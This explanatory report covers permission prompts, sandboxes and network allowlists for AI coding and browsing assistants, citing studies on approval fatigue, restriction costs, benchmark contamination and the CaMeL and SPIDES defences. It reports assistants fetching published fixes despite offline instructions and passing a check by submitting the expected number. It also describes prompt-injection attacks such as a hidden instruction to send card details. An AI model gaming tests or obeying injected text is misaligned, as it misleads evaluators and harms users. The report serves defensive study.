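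Planting a dangerous request is a better test of attention. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

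Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product, and testers with no project of their own at stake may have been less careful than real developers. Yan's results are more favorable to human approval. Subtracting the reported differences puts approval of each action about 5.6 points ahead of automated review, but that gap is too small to mean much when a typical group had fewer than 40 people. Those participants also saw only 18 prompts, with the actions described in everyday language, so they had little time to tire and no shell commands to interpret.

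In surveys, developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers, though many admit to shortcuts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, but 33.6% said they skimmed them, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

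In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 36% of respondents often approved access to the internet, outside services or connected tools without close review, the highest share for any of seven types of action. The lowest was 21%, for reading secrets. Developers who knew of security incidents involving assistants were more likely to approve something without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), so warning people about the danger is unlikely to be enough to make them review requests closely.

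Approval can fail because of the prompt as well as the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of assistants mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt left out information they needed. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

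### Illustration: one day's load

Suppose an assistant makes 400 requests in a day and rules settle 95% of them. That leaves 20 for a person to review, which takes 10 minutes at 30 seconds each. Without the rules, reviewing all 400 would take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

The numbers are invented, but the 95% is close to the figure in OpenAI's snapshot, where 92.8% of all actions, not just network requests, stayed inside the sandbox.

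Ten minutes of approvals is manageable for one assistant. A developer who runs ten would have 200 requests to review, which would take 100 minutes. To cut that to 20 minutes, the rules would have to settle 99% of all requests without the developer. The assistant also has to wait for each answer. If a question arrives at the start of an hour-long meeting, the job is held up for an hour, even if the decision takes only 30 seconds.

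### Illustration: rare harms and false alarms

A detector could look through the requests and flag only the suspicious ones. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that the detector flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, 100 are harmful and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of flags that are right is

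90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

At 400 requests a day, the developer would see about four false alarms daily and a harmful request once every 25 days. By then, the developer would have dismissed about 100 false alarms and would be more likely to dismiss the real one out of habit.

Catching more of the harmful requests would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the detector caught all of them, that share would be about 1.0%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%. Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% for its two-stage reviewer, which also missed 5.7% of artificial attempts at data theft. With those error rates, about 2.3% of flags would be correct, still assuming that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful.

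The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. If a person has to review every flag, a detector this imprecise mostly tires the reviewer. If a flag instead blocks the action and the assistant tries another way, a false alarm usually leads to one retry. Anthropic's auto mode takes this second approach and calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### How narrowing helps the reviewer

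Limiting a connection improves these odds because rules can remove harmless requests before they reach the detector. If the rules settle 95% of the same assistant's requests over 25 days but leave the harmful one for review, the same detector checks only the remaining 5%.

| | No rules | Rules settle 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to review | 10,000 | 500 |
| Harmful requests among them | 1 | 1 |
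| Expected false alarms | About 100 | About 5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 15% |

A flag is now about 17 times as likely to be right, even though the detector hasn't improved, and a person could properly investigate all five false alarms.

The reviewer can catch a harmful request only if the rules don't already allow it. A broad rule, such as one that allows all of GitHub, saves the reviewer at least as much work as a narrow one but can let harmful uploads through. If half of all harmful requests went to permitted destinations, the reviewer would never see that half, however good the detector was.

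OpenAI therefore advises users who get too many routine reviews to adjust the boundary instead of teaching the reviewer model to approve more. It recommends precise exceptions, such as one for the command that runs a project's tests. An exception for every command that starts with `python` or `curl` can remove the boundary. Tired users tend to remove it, and Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let any code run, so the commands those rules would have allowed still reach the reviewer model.

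Less varied traffic also helps the reviewer. If the repair job normally only downloads packages from a registry, an upload to an unknown server stands out.

The question also gets easier to answer. Without a sandbox, the developer has to decide whether to run `python3 setup.py`, and deciding well means reading the script and everything it calls. With Claude Code's sandbox, the script can start without a prompt. If it tries to contact a server that isn't on the allowlist, the proxy blocks the connection and the developer gets a prompt naming that server. The developer may still not know what the script would send, but a package for reading spreadsheets has few good reasons to contact a server that nobody on the project recognizes.

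## What restricted access costs in programming work

Programming is a good area for measuring how much restrictions hinder an assistant, because automated tests can check whether it finished the job. *Permission Denied*, the most detailed comparison here, presents Boundary-Bench, a tool that runs the same tasks with and without security restrictions. The paper's four researchers, all at Accomplish AI, built the tool and recorded how many tasks each assistant completed and how much it spent on its AI model.

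### How the test worked

The 89 tasks come from version 2.1 of *Terminal-Bench*, a set of difficult jobs, such as compiling an old program or setting up a web server, that an assistant does by typing commands. Each task has its own environment, a human-written solution, and tests that check the result.

The researchers tested 12 combinations of a model and the software that operates it, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. Each combination attempted every task three times at each of three levels, for a total of 9,612 runs.

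| Level | Rights | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Administrator | Open | Any site |
| No administrator rights | Ordinary user | Open | Any site |
| Strict | Ordinary user, with further privileges removed | Read-only outside a small workspace | 205 domains, through a proxy |

The assistants got no warning about the limits. They found out about a blocked site only when the proxy refused a request.

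Going by the written solutions, 36 of the 89 tasks need at least one outside domain, and together these tasks use 30. The allowlist already had nine of those domains, and the researchers deliberately left the other 21 off rather than fit the list to the tasks. A real operator would probably add some of them, so the test restricts access more than a well-kept list would.

### Fewer finished tasks and higher bills

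At the strict level, the success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and cost rose by 16.0% to 167.3% across all 12 combinations. An assistant that did well on one measure could do badly on the other.

| Model | Success, open to strict | Cost of all 89 tasks | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% to 74.2% | $45.59 to $58.88 | $0.61 to $0.89 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% to 74.9% | $46.20 to $123.49 | $0.63 to $1.85 |
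| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% to 53.9% | $13.28 to $15.41 | $0.21 to $0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% to 55.1% | $113.89 to $138.21 | $1.74 to $2.82 |

The last column divides each bill by the number of tasks solved, which combines the two kinds of loss. Luna had the smallest rise in its bill, but it solved far fewer tasks, so each solved task cost about 55% more. Grok 4.5 kept most of its success by spending nearly three times as much on each solved task.

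These figures include seven tasks that nobody could complete at the strict level. Six of them require writing to folders that the strict level makes read-only, and one requires a blocked site. For each of the other 82, the researchers established that some permitted solution exists. Terminal-Bench's own solution still worked for 50 tasks, and the researchers wrote new solutions for 32. On these 82 tasks, the runs ended as follows:

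| Outcome | Open | No administrator rights | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The restrictions hardly ever made the assistants give up sooner. Instead, they kept working until time ran out or handed in work that failed the tests. Even when they succeeded at the strict level, they took 13% more time and used 26% more tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) than the same assistants did on the same tasks at the open level.

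### How much of the loss comes from the network

No level restricted the network alone, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of limiting internet access. Removing administrator rights, with the network still open, accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost on the 82 tasks. The last step accounted for the other 1.8 points, but it limited the network, the files and the remaining privileges at once.

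The 1.8-point difference may also be partly due to chance. Four of the 12 combinations did better at the strict level than with only their administrator rights removed, and there is no obvious reason why extra restrictions would help. A rough calculation that treats all the runs as independent gives a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the extra restrictions had no effect, a difference that large would occur about one time in seven.

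The network's effect could also be larger than 1.8 in other set-ups. An assistant without administrator rights already can't install software in the usual way, so blocking its downloads may do less harm than blocking the same downloads for an assistant that has those rights.

The researchers also audited the tasks, which gives another way to estimate the network's share. For each of the 32 tasks where Terminal-Bench's own solution stopped working, they noted which limits broke it.

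| What broke the original solution | Tasks |
|---|---|
| File or privilege limits only | 15 |
| Network limits only | 6 |
| Both | 11 |

Network limits therefore played a part in 17 of the 32, but a broken solution is not the same as an impossible task. In two of the six network-only cases, the solution failed on a download that the task didn't need. In the other four, the same material was available from a permitted site. Across all 89 tasks, the network limit by itself ruled out only one, which asks for a count of the tokens in a dataset. The count requires a file from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, and no permitted site has a copy. (Thirteen runs passed this task anyway by submitting the expected number, perhaps from memory, because the test checks nothing else.)

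The allowlist is broad, which partly explains why so few tasks became impossible. Two of the replacement solutions fetch their data through the allowlist's entry for Amazon's customer storage, `*.amazonaws.com`, and others rely on copies on GitHub. If an operator removed those entries for safety, these solutions would stop working and more tasks would become impossible. The small effect measured here applies to a broad allowlist, and a narrow one could have a much larger effect.

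On the 32 tasks with a broken original solution, the last step accounted for a little over half of the extra cost, compared with about a quarter of the lost success on the 82 tasks. The average cost rose to 1.75 times its open-level value without administrator rights, and to 2.59 times at the strict level. Almost all the failures that the last step added were timeouts. Both results are what one would expect if blocked downloads mostly send assistants on long detours, although file limits can do that too.

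### How a blocked download becomes an expensive one

Refused network requests were the most common kind of denial. Of the 2,051 strict-level runs with complete records, 500 had at least one refused request. Those 500 runs averaged 10.5 refused requests each, and one had 171. Denied privileges appeared in 283 runs, about 1.4 times per run, and blocked file writes appeared in 158 runs, once per run.

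The researchers estimate that 62% of the refused requests were repeats, sent to a destination that the proxy had already refused in the same run. Some came from the assistant trying again, but package installers also retry automatically. Five tasks accounted for just over half of all refusals, and 14 tasks had none.

One task needs RStan, a package for the statistical language R. CRAN, the main archive of R packages, isn't on the allowlist, and in 31 of the 36 strict-level runs the proxy refused a request to one of CRAN's main servers. The assistants then tried other copies of CRAN until they found that Ubuntu's software archive, which is on the allowlist, also carries RStan. Nearly all of them then calculated the right estimates.

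All of those runs still failed the task, which assistants had passed 88.9% of the time at the open level. The tests open a new R session, which couldn't find RStan because the assistants had installed it in their own folders. The network limit slowed the assistants down, but they failed because of where they could write files. Anyone who looked only at the refused requests and the final score would probably have blamed the network.

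When no permitted site has a ready-made version of a tool, an assistant may build the tool itself. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex on two such tasks, with 100 runs of each task at the open level and 100 at the strict level. One task compiles CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language. The other builds Caffe, an older machine-learning library, and uses it to train a model on a standard set of small images.

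The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks (2.9 times for CompCert and 3.0 times for Caffe). The success rate stayed at about 84% for CompCert but fell from 90% to 29% for Caffe. After reading the strict-level transcripts, the researchers attributed almost all of the extra cost to workarounds. When a route was blocked, the assistant built a set of tools from source code or looked for substitute data instead. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

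On the 50 tasks whose original solution still worked, the strict level raised the average cost by only 14%, so tripled costs are not typical. The researchers chose the two tasks above to compare one that kept its success rate with one that didn't, and file and privilege limits hindered both.

### How far these results carry over

All of this evidence comes from one set of tasks, many of which involve installing system software or compiling old programs. Restrictions interfere most with that kind of work, so they would probably affect a developer who mostly wants changes to an existing project less.

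Each task had only three runs per level, and the main comparison has no confidence intervals, so small differences between assistants mean little. The choice of software can matter more than the restrictions do. Luna's success rate at the open level fell from 71.9% in Codex to 34.5% in Grok Build, xAI's coding software.

Accomplish AI employs the researchers and paid for the study. They measured only the drawbacks of the restrictions and didn't attack the assistants, so the results can't show whether the strict level provides enough protection to justify those drawbacks.

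Telling the assistants about the limits might also have saved money, though Boundary-Bench didn't test this. An assistant that knows it can reach Ubuntu's archive but not CRAN has no reason to try one CRAN server after another.

### Why scores from open-internet tests mislead

Comparing scores on the same tasks with and without the internet can be badly misleading when the tasks come from public projects. The answers to those tasks are often online, whereas in real work nobody has published the fix for the bug yet. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination when an assistant solves a test with information it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates.

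Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports tests by Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real bugs that programmers have since fixed. Jain had an AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 57% of them, the assistant had copied the published fix from the web almost word for word. Cursor then deleted each project's later history and allowed connections only to package registries. Opus 4.8's score dropped from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

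Those drops mostly reflect lost access to the answers, so they don't show how much a restricted connection hinders honest work. Results from an older model, Opus 4.6, give a better idea. It lost less than one point under the same restrictions, both on SWE-bench Pro and on a version covering several programming languages. Jain found that newer models look up fixes far more often, so Opus 4.6 probably lost little except honest uses of the web. Those uses seem to have helped very little with repairs inside an existing project.

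*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a comparison of the software that operates coding models, at first only instructed the assistants to stay offline. In 312 of 439 runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the assistant fetched the published fix anyway. Claude models did so in 4 of 445 runs. Of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs that fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The study threw out all results from connected runs and blocked the network.

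Checking for copied answers afterwards is not a dependable substitute for restricting internet access. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) asked assistants to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. In one version of the test, the assistants had open internet access and were explicitly told not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the source code. But the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks, and Yang and colleagues decided to keep the internet off.

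### What the internet adds when the answers are blocked

A fairer comparison lets the assistant search the web but blocks access to the answer. In *BeyondSWE*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave coding assistants tools for searching the web and reading pages, but blocked the project that each task came from. The 500 tasks were a good test of search because many need knowledge from outside the project. Most models improved with search, but the gains were limited and uneven. Assistants often found relevant information but failed to turn it into a change that worked with the installed version of the software.

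Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in Codex with two sets of instructions, the standard ones and a set that encouraged it to search as it worked. Its average score rose from 48.48 to 56.65. This measures better use of search and doesn't compare an open connection with a closed one, but it does suggest which jobs depend most on outside information:

| Kind of task | Gain, in points |
|---|---|
| Fixing bugs that require scientific or engineering knowledge | 19.4 |
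| Fixing bugs that involve another project | 8.9 |
| Adapting a project to a new version of a package | 4.2 |
| Writing a project from a specification | 0.1 |

The first and last rows probably differ because a specification already contains what the assistant needs to know, while a bug in a quantum physics program may make no sense without a paper or a manual. An operator who stops the assistant from reading online, as well as from sending data, would lose the most on that kind of debugging.

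Blocked requests give another estimate of how often assistants need the network. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) had assistants update software documentation with no connection except to the model's provider, then examined 683 runs on tasks where no assistant had produced an acceptable result. The assistant had tried to use the network in 73 of them. In 63 of those, it didn't need the network for a correct answer and was mostly trying to install packages or check its work. In the other 10, or 1.5% of the 683 runs, it was looking for outside evidence that a correct answer required.

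That is probably an underestimate, because an assistant that expects to be offline may not try at all. But allowing web access was also a problem. In an earlier pilot that did so, 26 of 85 runs found the real project's finished documentation.

Letting assistants search stored web pages instead of the live web can prevent some of these problems. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) lets assistants search a copy of the web from 1 October 2026 but not download packages, code or data. It also includes only tasks that still require a lot of engineering after the assistant has found the relevant public work, so a search can't supply the whole answer.

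### The operator's share of the work

Someone also has to maintain the restrictions. The 205-domain list covered only nine of the 30 domains that the Terminal-Bench solutions use. An operator would have to find and evaluate the other 21, and the next batch of tasks would require more. OpenAI promises to do part of this work for Codex users by updating its preset list as programming tools change.

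Operators can easily forget to remove old entries from an allowlist. RubyForge, a code-hosting site that closed in 2014, is still on both the Codex preset and the Boundary-Bench list. An unused entry doesn't make anyone's work fail, so nothing prompts the operator to remove it. An abandoned domain can then pass to a new owner while it is still on the list.

A list of allowed sites that suits the work avoids many refusals. *BixBench3* (2026), a set of computational biology tasks, allows CRAN and Bioconductor, an archive of R packages for biologists, along with the usual registries. Its instructions list the sources the assistant can use freely. If none of them has a tool or dataset, the assistant can request access to another site. With this list, the assistants that needed RStan could have downloaded it directly from CRAN.

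Even a suitable package registry may need more specific rules. *Avalon-M1* gives an example from training on Go programming tasks. Go's public package server will supply any later version of the project a task is based on, including the version with the fix. Blocking the server would stop the assistant from installing ordinary packages, so the operator has to write rules for particular addresses on the server, and those rules differ from task to task.

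Diagnosing failures also takes time. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, strict-level runs passed 46.7% of the time when they had at least one denial and 66.2% when they had none. But harder tasks also tend to produce more denials, so a denial in the log doesn't prove that the restriction caused the failure.

Sometimes the assistant completes the task but the operator's test wrongly fails it. One task requires a working copy of SQLite, a small database program. At the strict level, every run failed because the test checked for the program only in the standard system locations, where the assistants could no longer install anything. When the researchers changed the test to check the assistant's workspace too, 80.6% of the runs passed. They had to correct five tests in this way, and an organisation that moves existing work into a sandbox should expect some of its own tests to need similar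 corrections.

Before paying for any AI runs, an operator can find many of these problems by rerunning the commands that completed earlier jobs under the new restrictions. In the Boundary-Bench results, 83.5% of the additional failures on solvable tasks occurred on the 32 tasks whose original solution no longer worked. The operator can then run new jobs in a log-only mode, like the one in *Avalon-M1*, to see which sites the restrictions would have blocked. Because that mode blocks nothing, the trial should use a sandbox with no private data.

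## What restricted access costs in web research and online errands

How much a restriction hinders an assistant depends mainly on what the task needs from the web. A programming assistant works mostly inside its own sandbox, so it can often build or find a substitute for a download that the proxy blocks. An assistant that researches a question or runs an errand has fewer substitutes. To book a train for Friday, for example, it needs the rail company's server both to look up fares and to buy the ticket.

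### Four kinds of web task

| What the task needs | Example | Stored copies only | Live pages at public addresses only | A set of sites chosen for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled facts | The year a bridge opened | Works if the collection has the page | Works | Works if a suitable site is in the set |
| Fresh facts | Friday's train fares | Usually fails | Partly: a news site's front page keeps one address, but a fare search creates a new one | Works |
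| Pages behind a login | An order history | Fails, because the crawler has no account | Usually fails | Works if the user is signed in |
| Actions | Booking, paying, posting | Fails | Fails | Works if the assistant may click and type there |

A rule that allows only reading methods, such as GET, permits the first two kinds of task on any site. It may also permit the third if the user has already signed in, but signing in and paying normally require a POST request.

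Many errands need several kinds of access. Someone who wants a refund for a late train has to know the company's rules, look up the delay, open the booking and submit a claim. An assistant limited to stored copies of web pages, as in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, could explain the rules but would have to leave the rest to the user.

### What search adds to a model's own knowledge

Settled facts are the ones a model is most likely to have learned in training, so losing web access hurts its answers less than the number of factual questions would suggest. One way to measure this effect is to give the same model the same questions with and without search.

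Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, written to be hard for specialists and hard to answer with a quick search. The website gmagazine gives the scores for Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model gives the test conditions. A web summary of Anthropic's tests, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, covers Claude Mythos Preview. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists the results that DeepSeek published for one of its models.

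| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Conditions with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 | At most 1 million tokens |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | At most 3 million tokens, with regular condensing of earlier work |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | Tools not described |

The gain can't all be attributed to search, because Anthropic's tools also let the model run code. Web access was also limited, since Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam. Anthropic had another model look for copied answers and marked those answers wrong. Because conditions differed, comparing one model's gain with another's is risky.

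Search matters more for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find. With web access and a budget of 10 million tokens, Opus 5 working alone scored 90.8%, according to Steel.dev, a site that tracks test results. Ten copies working as a team, also with web access, scored 93.6%, according to Anthropic.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *LiveBrowseComp* that AI systems could answer up to 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without tools. Even with tools, the systems often relied on what they already knew instead of what they found. The paper predates Opus 5, so subtracting its figure from Opus 5's score gives only a rough idea of what the web adds.

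Some of a high BrowseComp score may also come from leaked answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the model's score from 74.72% to 74.01% after Anthropic improved its check and found nine more questions that the model had solved in unintended ways.

Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, ran a cleaner comparison. Each model answered the same questions twice, first with no tools and then with two, one to search a fixed collection of documents and one to read them. The models couldn't run code or visit the live web.

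| Questions | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 from BrowseComp-Plus: identify something from obscure clues | 52.5% to 85.0% | 16.3% to 27.5% | 5.0% to 16.3% |
| 71 from DeepSearchQA: many ask for every item that fits | 70.4% to 90.1% | 23.9% to 38.0% | 12.7% to 39.4% |
| 68 from Total Recall QA: many ask for a count or calculation | 86.8% to 94.1% | 50.0% to 66.2% | 39.7% to 57.4% |
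| 204 from HotpotQA: connect facts from different pages | 89.7% to 94.6% | 36.8% to 65.7% | 27.5% to 70.1% |

GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the three, gained 32.5 points from search on the obscure questions but only 4.9 on HotpotQA, where it already knew or could infer most answers. Qwen, the smallest, gained 42.6 points on HotpotQA but only 11.3 on the obscure questions, most of which it failed even with search. An operator who runs a small model without web access should therefore expect much lower scores on ordinary questions. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

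All these gains came from stored documents, which suggests that an assistant limited to stored copies can still get much of the value of search. But the researchers kept only questions that their collection could answer, and a stored collection may not answer a real user's questions.

### What a stored collection misses

An assistant working from a stored collection of web pages can fail because the collection lacks the necessary page or because its search doesn't find that page. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures only the second kind of failure, because its collection was built to include the pages needed to answer its questions.

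The researchers began with BrowseComp's questions and answers and asked OpenAI's o3 model to find web pages that supported each clue. The model found no usable evidence for 124 of the 1,266 questions. The researchers dropped another 137 because they couldn't save at least one of the pages the model cited. Student annotators spent over 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions and kept 830. The researchers then added pages on similar subjects to make the search harder, for a total of 100,195 documents.

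The collection therefore contains the evidence for every remaining question, usually more than once. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) counted a median of two copies of each answer, and up to ten. A general web crawl doesn't guarantee that the evidence is there, so scores on BrowseComp-Plus understate what an assistant loses when it moves from the live web to stored pages. The 137 dropped questions, 12% of those for which o3 had offered evidence, hint at the difference, although o3 had invented some of the addresses that failed.

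The results depended heavily on the search engine, even though the collection contained all the evidence. Chen and colleagues compared BM25 with an embedding model. BM25 is a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, while an embedding model turns texts into lists of numbers and matches them by meaning.

| How the model got its documents | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
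| BM25 keyword search | 14.6% | 55.9% |
| Embedding search | 35.4% | 70.1% |
| Embedding search, plus a tool for reading whole documents | 43.6% | Not tested |
| Researchers supplied the right documents | 93.5% | Not tested |

These are 2025 models, and newer ones do much better. The comparison still matters to an operator, because replacing live search with an in-house index also replaces a commercial search engine with whatever the operator can build. Part of the resulting loss in performance comes from weaker search rather than missing pages, and a better index can recover that part.

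A stronger model can partly make up for a basic search engine. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.0% using BM25 on a collection about 5,500 times as large. It still missed 34 questions across the four sets, but when Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues gave it the relevant documents, it answered 32 of those 34 questions correctly.

Researchers can measure how often the page itself is missing only with a collection that nobody assembled for the test. Two later projects tried to match BrowseComp questions to such collections. *CORE* (2026) gives the size of the Wikipedia version.

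| Collection | Documents | Assembled for the questions? | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100,195 | Yes | 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 |
| BrowseComp-Wikipedia | 6,083,989 | No | 232 |
| CMASS | 553 million | No | 80, of which 37 kept their original wording and answer |

CMASS kept fewer than a tenth of BrowseComp-Plus's questions despite having thousands of times as many documents. The true share of questions answerable from its half-billion pages could be far higher, because CMASS set a much stricter standard than a user would. It required evidence for every detail in a question, including details that weren't needed to find the answer, and evidence against every plausible rival answer. It also relied on BM25 to find that evidence, so it may have rejected questions whose evidence was in the collection.

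That share has a large effect on the score. If *c* is the share of questions the collection can answer, GPT-6.1 Sol's results on the obscure questions give an estimate:

score = *c* × 85.0% + (1 − *c*) × 52.5%

With full coverage, the score is 85.0%. It falls to about 69% if the collection covers half the questions and to about 56% if it covers a tenth. The lower figures assume that the model can answer the uncovered questions from memory as often as the covered ones, and that an unsuccessful search doesn't mislead it. Both assumptions are probably too optimistic for questions about recent events.

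A larger collection doesn't help with facts that are newer than the collection. *CORE* uses a copy of Wikipedia from 1 November 2023, which has nothing about later events. CMASS's researchers also found that some of the original benchmark answers were out of date, so a page that was right when the crawler saved it can now be wrong.

None of these studies tested the same model on the same questions with both the live web and a stored collection, as Boundary-Bench did with open and restricted sandboxes for programming. It is therefore still uncertain how much worse a model performs with stored pages than with live ones, even on questions about settled facts.

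### Wider access with rules that follow the data

Logging in and taking actions require live sites. The assistant can be limited to a set of live sites chosen for the task, but anything it reads on those sites can still influence what it does there. The main alternative, information-flow control, leaves internet access broad and controls how data moves through the assistant. Each piece of data is labeled with its source and who may see it, and a program outside the model checks those labels before every action. The theory behind this method dates from the 1970s.

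CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, applies the idea to AI assistants. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short Python program that sets out the steps.
2. A second model reads untrusted material, such as incoming emails. It has no tools and can't change the plan.
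3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call.

If a malicious email replaces a colleague's address with the attacker's, the interpreter can detect that the new address came from untrusted text and block any attempt to send a private file to it.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

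CaMeL relies on tools with predictable effects, such as one that sends an email. A browser has few such tools, because a click might open a link or delete an account, depending on the button. A web page also mixes text from its owner, users and advertisers, and the browser can't always distinguish these sources.

### How SPIDES handles a web page

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts information-flow control to assistants that use a browser. Its example is a shop page that shows a product's name and price, a customer review containing a hidden instruction, and the last digits of the user's saved card.

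Each piece of text gets a trust label and a secrecy label. The trust label records whether the site's operator vouches for the text, and the secrecy label lists who may receive it. The price is trusted and public, the review is public but untrusted, and the card details are trusted, but only the user and the shop may receive them.

In SPIDES, the user keeps a list of trusted sites, and the operators of those sites supply the labels. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public. It assumes that the user has accounts only on trusted sites, so the others should have none of the user's private data.

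The assistant starts the job having read nothing untrusted or secret. SPIDES keeps it that way by masking any such text with a placeholder. On the shop page, the assistant can read the price but sees only placeholders for the review and the card.

If the user wants a summary of the review, the assistant passes the placeholder to an isolated model that has no tools. The summary comes back as another placeholder, which the assistant can deliver to the user without reading it. The hidden instruction therefore never reaches the model that controls the browser.

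If the assistant needs to know what the hidden text says before it can decide what to do, it can ask SPIDES to reveal the placeholder, but this changes the assistant's record for the rest of the job. Once it reads the review, it counts as influenced by untrusted text, and once it reads the card details, it counts as holding information meant only for the user and the shop. If it reads several private items, its list of permitted recipients shrinks to those allowed to see all of them.

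**Checking each action.** SPIDES applies two tests:

- *Trusted action*: nothing untrusted has influenced the assistant or what it is about to send.
- *Permitted flow*: the destination may receive all the private data involved.

On a trusted site, where the user may be logged in, any click, form submission or visit to a page must pass the trusted-action test. Filling in a form without submitting it needs to pass only one of the two tests, and so does any action on an untrusted site. If an action doesn't meet these requirements, SPIDES asks the user. It always blocks tools that run arbitrary code in the browser.

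If the assistant reveals both the review and the card details, and the review contains an instruction to send them to a stranger's site, the action fails both tests. But if nothing untrusted has influenced the assistant, SPIDES lets it send the card details anywhere, on the reasoning that no attacker can have caused the action. This protects the user from outsiders but not from an assistant that types the card number into the wrong form. Limiting the assistant to a narrow set of sites would prevent some of those mistakes.

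Tests of an earlier design, UCM, show why SPIDES keeps track of text after revealing it. Like SPIDES, UCM masks untrusted text, but its isolated model can return a number or a choice from a fixed list, which the assistant then uses freely. Attacks that planted false data instead of instructions succeeded between 43.3% and 63.3% of the time against UCM, depending on the model, while none succeeded against SPIDES.

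### What SPIDES costs

Zverev and colleagues tested the system on 28 linked imitation websites, including a shop, a search engine and a social network. They ran 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, each five times. In attacks that used planted instructions, they replaced the model's response with the attacker's chosen actions as soon as the model received the instructions. The attack results therefore depend little on how well each model resists being fooled.

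The overall figures below combine the separate results that the researchers give for different kinds of task and attack.

| Model | Tasks completed, undefended to SPIDES | Attacks that succeeded, undefended to SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% to 86.1% | 95.7% to 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% to 77.2% | 95.0% to 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% to 82.2% | 92.5% to 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% to 69.3% | 71.8% to 0% |
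| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% to 67.1% | 57.5% to 0% |

Three models lost between 5 and 11 points. Opus 5.5 improved because its provider's safety filters refused some tasks when passwords were visible, and masking hid the passwords. This gain is specific to those filters, so the other rows are a better guide to how much SPIDES lowers scores.

Model charges were also higher with SPIDES, averaging between $0.37 and $1.42 per run, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 undefended. These estimates do not include the discounts that providers give for repeated input.

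SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. SOPGuard, which asks the user for approval when data moves from one site to another, averaged 0.22, but between 53.2% and 73.2% of the attacks succeeded against it, depending on the model.

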